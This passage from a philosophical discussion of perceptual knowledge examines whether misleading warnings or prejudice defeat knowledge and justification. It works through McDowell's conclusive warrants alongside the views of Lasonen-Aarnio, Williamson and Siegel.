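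The disagreement probably arises because McDowell thinks that people must be able to give their reasons and Dretske does not, a difference that Graham and Pedersen mention. The stubborn shopper can say "I see that it is green", but her friend has just given her a reason to doubt that, and she has no reply.

### Knowing unreasonably

Some philosophers accept that the stubborn shopper knows. In a case that Lasonen Aarnio uses in *Unreasonable knowledge* (2010), Suzy sees that an object is red, and a trustworthy authority then tells her, falsely, that red lighting would make anything there look red. Lasonen Aarnio asks what would stop Suzy from knowing if she kept her belief. On one popular account, knowledge is safe belief, meaning that the person could not easily have held a similar belief that was false. Suzy's belief was safe when she formed it, and it stays safe if she simply retains it,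 because the authority's mistake does not change the lighting. Moeller also concludes that failures of safety cannot explain all our judgements about defeat, but he counts this as a difficulty for the view that knowledge is nothing more than safe belief.

Lasonen Aarnio doesn't think that Suzy is behaving well. Suzy might follow the rule of believing that a tie is green whenever she sees that it is, whatever anyone says about the light. This rule never leads to a false belief, but anyone who adopts it also becomes disposed to believe that a tie is green when she only seems to see that it is. In the 100 shops, a shopper who ignored every warning would end up with 90 true beliefs and ten false ones, while one who heeded every warning would have 80 true beliefs and no false ones. The second shopper would miss out on ten pieces of knowledge, but her policy is more reasonable for anyone who cares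 about avoiding error.

So in the ten shops where the friend is wrong, a stubborn shopper would know the tie's colour but be unreasonable to believe it. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people deny that the shopper knows because, in ordinary cases, people come to know things by being reasonable. We may also be reluctant to reward a bad habit. Lasonen-Aarnio compares the shopper to a mountaineer who climbs a very hard route on Annapurna and succeeds only because she carries no spare gas. We can rightly criticise the mountaineer for taking the risk, but she did reach the top.

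This argument is awkward for McDowell because it resembles his own argument about fallible capacities. If the shopper's mistakes under green lamps do not count against what she sees in daylight, it is hard to see why the mistakes she makes by ignoring true warnings should count against what she believes when she ignores false warnings.

McDowell's best answer is that the stubborn shopper is at fault even on the occasion when she gets the colour right. Being misled by the lamps in one shop does not mean she did anything wrong in another. But McDowell describes perception in adults as a rational capacity, and using it well includes taking doubts about the light seriously when there are grounds for them. The shopper who ignores her friend fails to do this, even though the tie is green. This answer depends on the starting point of McDowell's argument, the requirement that a knower be able to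 recognise her warrant. A philosopher who accepted conclusive warrants but rejected that requirement would have little reason to deny that the stubborn shopper knows.

Lasonen Aarnio considers another explanation of why we deny it, which depends on a possibility that Williamson has defended. Moeller explains that, for Williamson, someone can know something even when it is almost certain on her evidence that she doesn't. To see how, suppose that in the example of the ties the friend also gives correct warnings about 40 more shops, where green ties hang under green lamps. The shopper can't see the colour of those ties, because white ones would look the same. If her evidence includes the fact that the tie in front of her is green, the probability that it is green stays at 1 when her friend warns her. But she sees the colour of only ten of the 50 green ties she is warned about, so the probability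 that she knows it is green falls to 0.2. Perhaps people notice that she probably doesn't know and conclude that she doesn't.

Lasonen Aarnio thinks this works for some cases of deceptive lighting but not for all cases. For example, Fred puts one red ball and one black ball into a bag, then draws a ball and replaces it 10,000 times. He gets the red ball every time. Most people would say he no longer knows there is a black ball in the bag, yet the draws are not evidence that he failed to see it go in or was right about it only by luck.

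McDowell could not use this explanation anyway. For him, the shopper's evidence includes her seeing that the tie is green, not just its being green. If she may still rely on that evidence after a warning, it makes it certain that she sees that the tie is green. So he has to say that the warning removes her right to rely on what she sees.

### When an outlook shapes the look

In all these cases, nothing is wrong with the person's experience, and the difficulty comes from what someone tells her. In *The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel argues that a person's own beliefs and fears can reduce or remove an experience's power to justify, even if she never learns of their influence. Her main example is a probably apocryphal story about early users of microscopes. A man believes, on poor grounds, that sperm cells contain tiny embryos, and because of this belief he seems to see an embryo when he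 looks at a sperm cell through his microscope.

If this experience supported his theory as well as any other experience would, he could make an unjustified belief justified just by looking at something the belief had made him see. Siegel thinks this would be a form of confirmation bias, and that his experience has poor standing because the belief behind it does. Adam Pautz objects that a hallucination shaped by someone's outlook might be replaced, without any noticeable change, by an accurate perception that the outlook did not shape. He finds it intuitive that an experience that feels the same throughout justifies equally well throughout. Siegel gives more weight to cases with a social history, such as racialised perception in the United States. Elsewhere she mentions a 12-year-old boy on a playground who might look to someone like a dangerous man of 20.

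The microscopist's case does not threaten McDowell's claim about conclusive warrants. No embryo is there, so the microscopist has a mere appearance, and McDowell can allow that an appearance produced in this way is a poor reason. Cases where the outlook produces an experience that happens to be accurate are harder for him. Suppose a shopkeeper distrusts a young customer, and his prejudice makes whatever the customer pockets look like a tie. This time it is a tie, so the shopkeeper's experience matches the facts, but he would have had the same experience if the customer had pocketed a handkerchief.

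In *The uneasy heirs of acquaintance*, Siegel asks McDowell whether he accepts a principle that would deal with the shopkeeper case. On this principle, someone is directly aware that a thing has a feature only if its having that feature explains why it looks that way to her. This gives the right verdict about Simone, to whom a certain green cube would normally look yellow. While she looks at the cube, someone stimulates her visual cortex, which accidentally makes it look green. Simone sees the cube, and it looks the colour it is, but she does not perceive its greenness. By the same principle, the shopkeeper does not see that the customer is pocketing a tie.

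But Siegel thinks the principle is too strict. She imagines a visual system that registers a banana's shape and texture but not its colour, and fills in yellow because things with that shape and texture are usually yellow. The banana is yellow, but that is not why it looks yellow. Since bananas are rarely grey, the perceiver could not easily have been wrong, and Siegel sees no problem with the perceiver's epistemic position. Dretske would deny that the banana's look is a conclusive reason to believe it is yellow, because he held that a person would not have a conclusive reason if the belief were false, and a grey banana would have looked yellow too. His interpreters Graham and Pedersen instead count a reason as conclusive if the belief is true in all the most similar situations in which the person has that reason, and the banana's look could pass that test.

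McDowell seems committed to something like the stricter view. He says that the colour itself is present to the perceiver, which is hard to make sense of if the colour plays no part in how the thing looks. He could still allow that the person recognises the banana as yellow from its other features, much as the birdwatcher recognises a cardinal. But if vision often works like this, he would have to accept that people see fewer colours, in his sense, than they think they do.

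In real life, prejudice and the facts probably often combine to produce an experience. The shopkeeper's experience may result partly from the shape of the tie in the customer's hand and partly from suspicion. Siegel can say that the suspicion reduces the experience's power to justify belief without eliminating it. A conclusive warrant doesn't come in degrees, so McDowell has to decide whether the shopkeeper saw that it was a tie or only seemed to.
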